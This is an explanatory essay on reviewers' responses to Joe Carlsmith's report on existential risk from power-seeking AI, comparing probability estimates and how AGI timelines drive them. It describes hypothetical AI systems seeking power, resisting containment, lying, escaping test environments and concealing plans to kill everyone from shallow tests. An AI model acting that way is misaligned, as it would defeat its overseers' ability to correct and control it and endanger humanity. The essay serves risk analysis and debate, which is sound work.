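# How Reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's Power-Seeking AI Report Linked Timelines to Risk

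## The report, its 2070 cut-off and its reviewers

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who in 2021 was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. In April of that year he released a long draft report on the chance that people build AI systems that seek power for themselves, then permanently lose control of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which ranged from a tiny fraction of one percent to more than 77%. These estimates differed partly because the reviewers disagreed about timelines, meaning when this dangerous kind of AI will arrive.

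Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. He considers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power in pursuit of the wrong objective, leaving out other dangers such as people misusing AI that works as intended. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable enough planner would have reason to acquire it and to stop people from taking it back. Such a system could resist efforts to contain the damage, unlike a crashed plane or a melted-down reactor. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he described the report's contents as his own rough and unstable views, not those of his employer.

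Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

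The bar for APS systems is lower than the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Carlsmith chose a weak condition on purpose and concedes that some systems that meet it might not threaten anyone. Many of his reviewers still write "AGI" when they discuss APS systems.

### Six premises and their product

The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gives each one a credence, or subjective probability, assuming all the premises before it are true.

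| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
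| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, because planning and strategic awareness look useful for the work people want AI to do. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do that work without together forming an APS system.

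Carlsmith gives the alignment premise 40% and finds it much harder to think about. He expects that a system that would never seek power under any circumstances would be very difficult to build with anything like current machine learning, where developers select for good measured behaviour but neither control nor understand the objectives behind it. But the premise covers only the situations a deployed system meets, and developers can also test the system, monitor it and limit what it can do. He adds in parentheses that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. He therefore considers timing when judging how difficult alignment will be, as well as when judging whether such systems will arrive.

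If safe systems are much harder to build and the incentives are strong, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy unsafe ones anyway and the others to feel pressure to follow. He still leaves a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar failure happens, partly because he expects warning shots first, meaning AI failures large enough to alarm the world but small enough to recover from, and partly because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. He gives a 40% chance that such a failure would lead to the end of human control, since a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than that. He says he has not thought much about the final premise.

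An appendix compresses the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product again rounds to 5%. Carlsmith added it because of concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so someone who splits a claim into enough steps can get a low probability for almost anything. He doubts that the shorter version helps much.

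Carlsmith also asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His low-end and high-end values for the six premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises, such as one that begins when somebody accidentally deploys a dangerous system. With this much uncertainty, small differences from 5% are not informative. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided 4% was more accurate and called the difference from 5% tiny.

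### What the cut-off does

The timelines premise is that APS systems will exist by 2070. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that this is false, so the argument does not assume that such systems, let alone AGI, will arrive by then. His 5% estimate covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070. It excludes a catastrophe caused by APS systems that first become feasible in 2071, or one that comes in 2075 from systems that arrived in 2060.

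Because each later premise assumes the timelines premise, the total splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(APS systems feasible by 2070) × P(catastrophe by 2070, given that they are feasible by 2070)

With Carlsmith's numbers, this is 5.1% = 65% × 7.9%. The 7.9% is the conditional risk, calculated by dividing 5.1% by 65%. Someone who was certain that APS systems would be feasible before 2070, but otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, would put the overall risk at 7.9%.

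The split also helps answer an early complaint about the report. On 30 April 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, commented that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. But 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the chance that APS systems won't be feasible in time, not from confidence that anyone will make them safe. The remaining 60 points are the probability Carlsmith gives to such systems being feasible but a later step in the chain to disaster failing, and Bensinger would have to argue that this figure is too high.

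The 2070 cut-off also applies to the conditional risk, so that figure doesn't measure only how dangerous APS systems are. If the systems become feasible in 2035, there are 35 years in which things can go wrong before the cut-off, compared with two if they become feasible in 2068. Someone who expects them early in the window therefore has a reason to give a higher conditional risk, even if extra years of preparation would make no difference. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he notes that a later end date, or the assumption that sufficiently advanced systems do get developed, would raise his estimates.

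Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He says the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive in any particular period, but adds that the further off the systems are, the less can be learned from present-day AI about the risks they will pose.

### Where the 65% comes from

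Carlsmith spends little space on the timelines premise. He says the 65% is his own subjective forecast, informed by several investigations at Open Philanthropy, and he offers a handful of outside figures next to it:

- A 2020 model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as an anchor and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gives more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
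- In mid-April 2021, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 54% to machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040, and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI.
- In a survey of AI experts published in 2017, the median chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 50% or above 30%, depending on how the surveyors asked. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year it was 10% or 3%.

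None of these milestones is an APS system, and several are much more demanding. The expert answers are also a poor guide, since rewording the question moved them from above 50% to almost zero, and Carlsmith advises against giving them much weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but would find a figure under 10% "weirdly confident". He also invites readers with other forecasts to use their own number, which is easy because the timelines premise comes first and no earlier premise has to change.

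### The reviews and their dates

Open Philanthropy used a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to ask outside reviewers for rough subjective probabilities on the premises and the conclusion, explaining that even rough numbers are preferable to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Carlsmith was available by email or phone while they read. On 16 December 2021, he published the answers of the reviewers who agreed, with some replies of his own, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). An academic economist who also wrote a review declined to have it published.

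The collection opened with ten reviews. The reviewers included academic philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, people who work on AI risk, and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist). The two reviewers who matter most for timelines are Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time.

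People often misdate most of the reviews to 2022, perhaps because Carlsmith posted the paper version of his report in June of that year. Kokotajlo and Soares wrote theirs in 2021, in response to the draft with the 5% estimate, and Soares's comments were public by 8 December, when Shah summarised them in his newsletter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, wrote his review in September 2022, some months after Carlsmith had moved to over 10%, and Carlsmith added it to the collection that October. A review by the philosopher Ben Levinstein was added in July 2023. The forecasting company Good Judgment separately recruited 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, whose first forecasts also date from September 2022.

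Some of the reviewers estimated the probability of slightly different claims. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used the three-premise version in the appendix. He replaced the definition of APS systems with his own concept, AI that can think long and deep enough to reach technologies such as lethal nanomachines, and warned that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from this change. His three credences multiply to 77%, which he thought was a bit too low. Kokotajlo judged his overall figure separately, and it is higher than the product of his six answers. Lifland's overall figure is the product of his credences in the six premises, and he estimated that the risk from AI by any route was somewhat higher, at 35% to 40%.

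Seven of the twelve reviewers now in the collection gave an overall probability below Carlsmith's 5%. Six of those seven gave 2% or less, and Thorstad went as low as 0.00002%. Neel Nanda, at 9%, and Levinstein, at 12%, were moderately above Carlsmith. The other three were much higher, with Lifland at 30%, Kokotajlo at 65% and Soares at more than 77%. Kokotajlo's and Soares's figures are well above the 40% that Carlsmith reached with his own most pessimistic inputs.

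## How much of the difference comes from the chance of AGI by 2070

Carlsmith and his reviewers disagree about both when APS systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. One way to separate these disagreements is to assign two people the same probability for the timelines premise, keep their other answers unchanged, and compare their overall risk estimates. By this test, differences in timelines account for little of the gap between Carlsmith and his most worried reviewers.

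The conditional risks and the two right-hand columns below were calculated for this reference. For most people, the conditional risk is the product of their answers on the later premises. Kokotajlo's is his stated total of 65% divided by 77%, because he did not get that total by multiplying. Wallace's leaves out the final premise, for which he gave no number.

| | Timelines premise | Conditional risk | Overall estimate | Overall, with Carlsmith's 65% on timelines | Carlsmith's overall, with this person's timelines |
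|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 90% | 77% | 59% | 6.7% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 84% | 65% | 55% | 6.1% |
| Lifland | 65% | 46% | 30% | 30% | 5.1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 17% | 2% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

Replacing Carlsmith's 65% chance of AGI by 2070 with Soares's 85% raises Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.7%. Giving Soares Carlsmith's 65% lowers his total from 77% to 59%, which is the same proportional change but more percentage points because his total is much larger. Soares's total is about 15 times Carlsmith's, with a factor of 1.3 coming from his timelines and 11.4 from his conditional risk. For Kokotajlo, the two factors are 1.2 and 10.7. Lifland has the same 65% as Carlsmith, so none of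 his higher total comes from this premise.

Carlsmith gives APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, so raising that to 100% would multiply his total by only about 1.5. The total could change much more for a reviewer who starts far below 65%. Wallace gives a 10% chance, and using Carlsmith's 65% instead would raise his total from about 2% to about 11%. Despite his low total, Wallace thinks catastrophe is about twice as likely as Carlsmith does if the systems do arrive. He puts the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 95% and the chance of that failure ending human control at 75%, compared with Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

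Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, answered Open Philanthropy's questionnaire in 2021 and estimated the risk at about 0.5% with his own timelines and about 1.3% with Carlsmith's. He thought Carlsmith's 65% was too high because strategic awareness seemed to him to require long-range planning, which he expected to be much harder to build than a human-level language model. He therefore expected many other very capable AI systems to come first, which he called an important part of his optimism about alignment. If he came to expect APS systems sooner, he would probably raise some of his other answers too, so 1.3% may be too low.

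Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gave no reasons for his 30% chance of AGI by 2070. He told Open Philanthropy that his most important disagreement was about the alignment premise, which he gave a 15% chance. Adopting Carlsmith's timelines would still leave his overall risk estimate below 1%.

The two anonymous reviewers had the shortest timelines of any reviewer, yet neither was very worried. Anonymous 1, a software engineer, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 90%, higher than Soares did, but the overall risk at only 2%, mainly because they expected warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Anonymous 2, a computer scientist, put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 99% and the overall risk below 0.001%. The overall risk can't exceed the chance of AGI by 2070, so when that chance is high, the overall risk could be almost anything.

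### Soares's case for short timelines

Soares's 85% is for his own concept of dangerous AI. Such AI is presumably harder to build than APS systems, so he might have given a higher probability using Carlsmith's definition. Soares's comments list six reasons why his probability of AGI in the next half-century or so is above 80%, and Carlsmith replied to most of them.

Soares first looked back fifty years, to about 1970. He found it plausible that AI had come further since then than it still had to go, even without counting the recent acceleration. Carlsmith was sympathetic but had wide error bars. He thought AI could turn out to be like brain emulation, where more than 50 years of impressive neuroscience may have brought researchers less than halfway, because the brain is complicated and the work requires gathering a huge amount of data.

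Soares put more weight on how people's reasons for doubt had changed. Around 2006, people said AGI was far off because AI couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. By 2021, AI had overcome nearly all of those barriers, and the ones people could still name were vague, such as programming that is "Actually Good". He argued that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away, and that AI had left that stage a few years earlier. He didn't know of any project on the brink of AGI, but he wouldn't have been very shocked to learn of one, either in two years or in 20.

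Carlsmith replied that AI still couldn't do a huge number of the tasks people do. Soares could treat them all as one last small step only by assuming that human mental work gets automated nearly all at once. In Ajeya Cotra's model, which Carlsmith relied on for his 65%, AI masters short tasks well before long ones. Carlsmith also doubted that researchers' inability to name hurdles was much evidence that there were none. Engineers can list the obstacles to a fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics, whereas AI researchers are "groping around" and might not recognise a hurdle if there were one. He could imagine AGI within five years without being very shocked, but two years was "pushing it".

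Soares conceded that the world might look the same whether a technology is fairly close or very close, and he said his argument did not mean that AGI was definitely imminent. The argument is a good reason not to rule out early dates, but it gives less support for putting the probability of AGI by 2070 at 85% rather than 65%.

Soares also thought Cotra's model was conservative, because he didn't expect AGI to need as much computation as a human brain and thought new insights could play a big part over 50 years. Carlsmith pointed out that her model already adjusts for better algorithms. Soares had also tried to set his expectations so that AI progress would be faster than predicted about as often as slower, and he ended up expecting a lot of progress. Carlsmith broadly agreed.

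Soares summed up his position as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to betting against 85% on such a demanding concept of AGI, but wanted to work out his own timelines first. He guessed that arguing about timelines wasn't the best use of their time, since most of his report was about what happens once the systems are feasible. Adopting Soares's timelines estimate would have changed Carlsmith's total by less than two percentage points, which supports that guess.

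### Kokotajlo, training compute and the years before 2070

Kokotajlo made a more quantitative case in a blog post about training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI system. He imagined what people could build with the techniques of 2020 and about a trillion times more compute. One example was OmegaStar, a network the size of a human brain that learns by playing tens of thousands of video games. He thought this much compute would very probably be enough for APS systems. He argued that anyone who gives that at least an 80% chance should give at least a 40% chance to a million-fold increase being enough, unless they have some reason to think the requirement falls near the top of the range. He expected bigger budgets, cheaper computation and better algorithms to combine to produce the million-fold increase by about 2030.

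In his reply to Kokotajlo's review, Carlsmith estimated the chance of APS systems by 2030, using numbers he said he was making up as he went along. He gave 35% to the simplest route, scaling up systems like the language model GPT-3 and then fine-tuning them. If that failed, he gave 40% to something like OmegaStar, and if that failed too, 10% to everything else. Together these gave about a 65% chance that a trillion-fold increase in compute would be enough. He put the chance for a million-fold increase at 25%, then took off five points for the time needed to gather data, recruit people, raise money and get huge training runs to work. This left about 20%, which felt high to him compared with his usual thinking.

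He also worried that the exercise relied on a trillion being an impressive number, and asked what answers people would have got from it in earlier decades. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have misled anyone. Before about 2010 there were no trends showing that larger networks work better, and the compute used for training was growing by a factor of ten or a hundred per decade, not 100,000 or more. An expert in 2010 who was told about a gigantic language model would probably have doubted that it could write grammatical English.

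By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was fairly narrow. Carlsmith accepted something close to Kokotajlo's rule for people who start with an 80% chance of AGI by 2070, but he had started at 65% and could spread his probability more evenly. Kokotajlo, who put his own estimate at 80% to 90%, later called this gap the crux and was struck that such a small difference had such large effects further on. He also entered his reading of Carlsmith's answers into an online model of AI progress and got about a 50% chance of a singularity, or runaway technological change, by 2033. That is far sooner than Carlsmith's own 20% for 2030 would suggest.

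The 2070 cut-off hides most of this disagreement. Kokotajlo gave a 77% chance of APS systems by 2070 and Carlsmith gave 65%, a difference of 12 points. For 2030 they gave about 50% and 20%, so with a 2030 cut-off, Kokotajlo's probability for the timelines premise would have been two and a half times Carlsmith's. Their figures also imply that if the systems arrive by 2070, the chance that they arrive by 2030 is about 65% for Kokotajlo and 31% for Carlsmith. Swapping the 2070 figures cannot show any effect that these earlier dates have on the conditional risk.

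Kokotajlo told Carlsmith that 20% and 50% were not very different for making decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter, especially to someone who believes the risk is much higher if the systems come early. Kokotajlo seems to believe this himself. According to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which relies on its author's memory of a podcast, Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030. He has also continued to take early dates seriously. His *AI 2027* scenario opens with the claim that superhuman AI will have more impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had.

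### The superforecasters

The forecasts that Good Judgment collected also show that a high credence in the timelines premise does little to determine a forecaster's estimate of the risk. Ten of its 21 superforecasters had expertise in AI. The 21 answered Carlsmith's questions separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to update in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the May figures with Carlsmith's own.

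| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, September 2022 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
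| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would arrive, that people would want to build them and that alignment would be hard. Their overall risk estimate was still a fifth of his, because they thought people would probably contain the damage. Replacing Carlsmith's timelines estimate with their 80% would raise his total to 6.3%, which would widen the gap.

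In September 2022, nine individual forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 80% or more. Their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.000009% to 15%, apart from one who answered "20% or around 0%". Seven others put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 35% or less, and none of them put the overall risk above 0.5%. Their doubts about timelines alone can't explain such low estimates, because a forecaster at 35% who accepted Carlsmith's conditional risk would have reached 2.8%. Unlike Wallace, most of those who doubted that the systems would arrive also doubted that they would be very dangerous.

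Good Judgment asked separately about AGI, and the May 2023 medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith notes that both answers can be right, since the definitions differ, but he questions whether that justifies such a large gap. Mistakenly using the 40% AGI forecast in his argument would cut his total from 5.1% to about 3.2%, a slightly bigger change than swapping his timelines for Soares's.

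### The multiple-stage fallacy

The swap uses everyone's answers to the separate premises as given, but Soares thought that splitting the argument into premises pushes the total down. If people try to look reasonably uncertain at every step, each answer drifts towards 50%, and the total for an argument with *n* steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. This is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared it mostly reflected the structure of the argument.

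He thought later steps should often get probabilities close to 100%. If the first couple of surprising predictions in a list come true, the reasoning behind the list was probably right, and the rest become much more likely. People rarely adjust enough for this. Soares tested this on himself by answering Carlsmith's six premises off the cuff. His answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%, compared with 77% from his three-step version. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because of this problem. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers came to only 0.4%, because he had expected closer to a couple of percent.

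Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates. Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival does not strictly require all three, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare or with a less competent research culture.

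Carlsmith's main reply was that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that several separate things must all happen. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He had already told Bensinger, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. The skill is in finding the steps an argument actually has. In his own argument, he thought that AI arriving and everyone dying as a result were clearly separate claims, and that three premises were close to the minimum. He didn't think catastrophes outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk, and even half would only double his 5%.

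Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the risk directly. Their May 2023 medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, below their overall estimate of 1%, as the fallacy would predict. But their September 2022 medians multiply to about 0.9%, above their overall estimate of 0.3%. Neither comparison is good evidence of bias, because a product of medians doesn't have to match the median of the forecasters' individual totals.

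In the swap, the fallacy mostly affects the conditional risk, because the timelines premise is a single step in every version of the argument. Kokotajlo's conditional risk is 57% if calculated from his six answers, instead of 84% from his stated total. With Carlsmith's timelines, his total would then be 37% instead of 55%. Soares's total would be 53% or 59%, depending on which version he used. All of these totals are at least seven times Carlsmith's 5.1%.

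A harder problem is that the swap changes only one answer. If Soares is right about how the steps are connected, learning that APS systems will arrive sooner should also make someone more worried about the later steps. Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when the systems arrive. The best link he could think of was that early arrival would suggest that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a well-known pessimist, "is right about stuff". On that view, raising Carlsmith's timeline estimate to Soares's 85% should also raise his conditional risk somewhat, putting his total above 6.7%.

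## Whether more time before AGI would lower the risk

Two invented forecasters, A and B, can show what swapping timelines figures misses. A gives a 77% chance of AGI by 2070 and B gives 65%, matching Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's figures for APS systems. The example divides the years before 2070 into an early period and a late one, and A expects AGI sooner than B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival | 50% | 25% |
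| Chance of late arrival | 27% | 40% |
| Overall risk if catastrophe is 40% likely whenever AGI arrives | 31% | 26% |
| Overall risk if catastrophe is 60% likely after early arrival and 20% after late arrival | 35% | 23% |

If the danger doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, A's total is about 5 points higher than B's, only because A thinks arrival by 2070 is more likely. If early arrival is three times as dangerous as late arrival, the gap grows to 12 points, because A also puts more probability on early arrival.

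In that second case, A and B still agree about how dangerous AGI would be at any given date, but their conditional risks are 46% and 35%. Giving B the same 77% chance of arrival as A would raise B's total risk only from 23% to 27%. Someone relying on that swap would attribute about 4 points of the 12-point gap in total risk to timelines and wrongly attribute the other 8 to a disagreement about danger.

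Apart from the effect of the cut-off, an early arrival of AGI could be more dangerous because it leaves people less time to prepare. A later arrival would just postpone the danger unless people used the extra years well.

### Soares on what extra years could buy

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares wrote that most of our chance of survival comes from having "more time than I expect". His three credences imply a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070, and 15 of those 23 points come from the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive by then. A later arrival could merely postpone the catastrophe, so Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070. According to a summary by Rob Bensinger, Soares would give us much better odds in that case. The 2070 cut-off can't explain that answer, so Soares must expect something about the world to improve in the meantime.

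His illustrative argument for survival gives a rough sense of how much more time might help. In it, the chance of having 20 years to prepare is 50% and the chance of survival is 22.5%. Making the 20 years certain would double the chance of survival to 45%, leaving a 55% chance of failure. More time helps less when the other two conditions, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture, are less likely. If the chance of a competent research culture were 10% instead of 60%, guaranteeing the 20 years would raise the chance of survival only from about 4% to 7.5%.

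Carlsmith objects that people might survive with less than 20 years. If he is right, the overall chance of survival is higher, but extra time raises it by less. Suppose there is a 50% chance of having 20 years, and the chance of survival is 45% with them and 20% without them. The overall chance is then 32.5%, and guaranteeing the 20 years would add 12.5 percentage points. It would add 22.5 points if survival without them were impossible.

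In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares gave a reason why years might matter so much. He was answering researchers who defend work that speeds up AI by arguing that it speeds up alignment even more. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, the research can finish with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if the work that sped it up also completed the other 900 person-years.

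In this model, moving AGI from 24 to 26 years away changes the outcome, but moving it from 10 to 20 years away does not. Soares says his real picture is more complex, but he suspects that alignment needs a lot of time for work that must be done in sequence. This is because alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times the size wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. Skilled newcomers tend to pursue their own new directions, and he sees no synergy between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher.

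A commenter on the same note doubted that the most important effect of AI research was its effect on timelines. The commenter cared more about the time between understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and having strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. On that view, the value of extra years depends greatly on when they come.

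### Preparation time and the deployment window

Preparation time runs from now until the first dangerous AI system. The deployment window opens when the first team has a sufficiently capable AI, and closes when that team or another one deploys such a system unsafely. A later date for AGI lengthens preparation time but does not by itself lengthen the deployment window.

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve within the window, though not harder than every technical problem people have faced. He compares hoping it will be easy enough to hoping that your code won't have bugs. He also doesn't expect researchers to solve it before the window opens, since the work "hasn't been going very well so far". Keeping the window open much longer would take a huge coordination effort across civilisation, which he thinks is beyond us.

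According to Bensinger's summary, Soares thinks AI's help with AI research might determine whether the "endgame" lasts three months or three years. But he expects the difference to matter much less for survival than how well prepared people are when the endgame begins.

He is pessimistic about the endgame mostly because of how he expects people to behave. He imagines a team that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, and retrains it until the plans no longer show up in shallow tests. Another team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it anyway, because a state has copied the code and is already using it more recklessly. Carlsmith thought the heads of leading AI companies would react much more strongly if they literally saw such plans, though he was less sure about subtler bad behaviour. He found the copied-code case "pretty imaginable".

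Carlsmith mainly replied that useful work can start before a final pause. He expected that, by default, researchers would spend years working with systems close enough to the dangerous kind to provide real evidence about the problem. They would get more and more help from AI tools. They would also deploy systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw them when necessary. He worried that people picture a "big red deploy button" that somebody presses with almost no idea what will happen.

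If Carlsmith is right, much of the best preparation happens late, so the speed of progress just before AGI may matter more than the date it arrives. AGI in 2035, after eight years of work with slightly weaker systems, could be safer than AGI in 2055 after six months of such work, though Soares would presumably prefer the 2055 scenario.

Carlsmith has since developed the idea of getting help from AI in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which considers handing much of the alignment work to AI systems. He worries that this help could come too late, because AI might automate AI research first and most other science only well into an intelligence explosion, when rapid feedback has already used up much of the time that alignment research needed. His more hopeful picture therefore also depends on the endgame lasting long enough for AI to help.

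Carlsmith also expected long delays between building a system and deploying it on a large scale. He pointed to self-driving cars and the slow adoption of electricity, and doubted that the military would give the first advanced AI it obtained control of nuclear weapons. These delays would come mostly from regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology, so they don't require anyone to be especially responsible about alignment. They would help less against a system that escapes during testing. Soares named this kind of accidental deployment as the main kind of catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

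Even if the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AGI arrives, as Carlsmith thinks, a delay could give researchers long enough to solve a harder problem than they otherwise could. Extra years add little if alignment is very easy, as it would be if AI systems "just do what you train them to do", or if it's so hard that no realistic delay would be enough. Time matters most between these extremes, which is where Soares places the problem.

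Wallace's review suggests a different reason to expect little from a delay. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. If so, people would learn to align these systems at about the same time as they learn to build them, whenever that is. Carlsmith's general answer in his report is that getting a technology to work is usually easier than getting it to work safely. People could build planes that flew long before they could build reliable ones. Most technologies became adequately safe after many accidents, but Carlsmith thinks AI may leave much less room for trial and error.

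### Warning shots

People are more likely to use extra years well if something convinces them of the danger. Carlsmith expected weaker systems to provide such warnings, perhaps by lying to people or breaking out of contained environments. He wanted these warnings to come early, while the systems are easier to control and there is still time to act.

Soares doubted there would be many large warning shots. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, because a gradual improvement in the quality of a system's thinking can produce a sudden jump in what it can do. As an analogy, he said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point.

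Soares also thought that civilisation would waste any warning it got. He called COVID-19 a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens and can make them more dangerous. By his account, only a handful of academics support that research and its benefits are dubious, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it and visible economic benefits. He added that researchers could dismiss an AI system's failure by saying the system was just too stupid.

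Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research "fairly compelling", but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked strong reactions. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could easily see this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to provoke this kind of response, but didn't expect one, because an AI would have to be dangerous enough to kill 50 million people and still weak enough to stop.

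Kokotajlo shared both of Soares's doubts. According to Carlsmith's summary of his review, he thought that much of the optimism about AI risk depends on warning shots or goes along with them, that there are many ways not to get suitable ones, and was pessimistic about civilisation's response. Consistent with this, he gives only a 4.5% chance, if the first three premises are true, that a trillion-dollar failure happens and humanity keeps control, compared with Carlsmith's 39%. These figures don't separate getting no warning from wasting one, because a large failure followed by a later takeover counts as a loss of control.

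In a follow-up, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) looked back at the pandemic as a practice run. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing", even though this was a far easier case than AI. He had some sympathy for the reply that the movement's advisers were young and new to government, and that if AGI is 20 years away, they will be much more senior when it matters. Later arrival could then lower the risk even without technical progress, but Soares doubted that sensible advisers have much influence.

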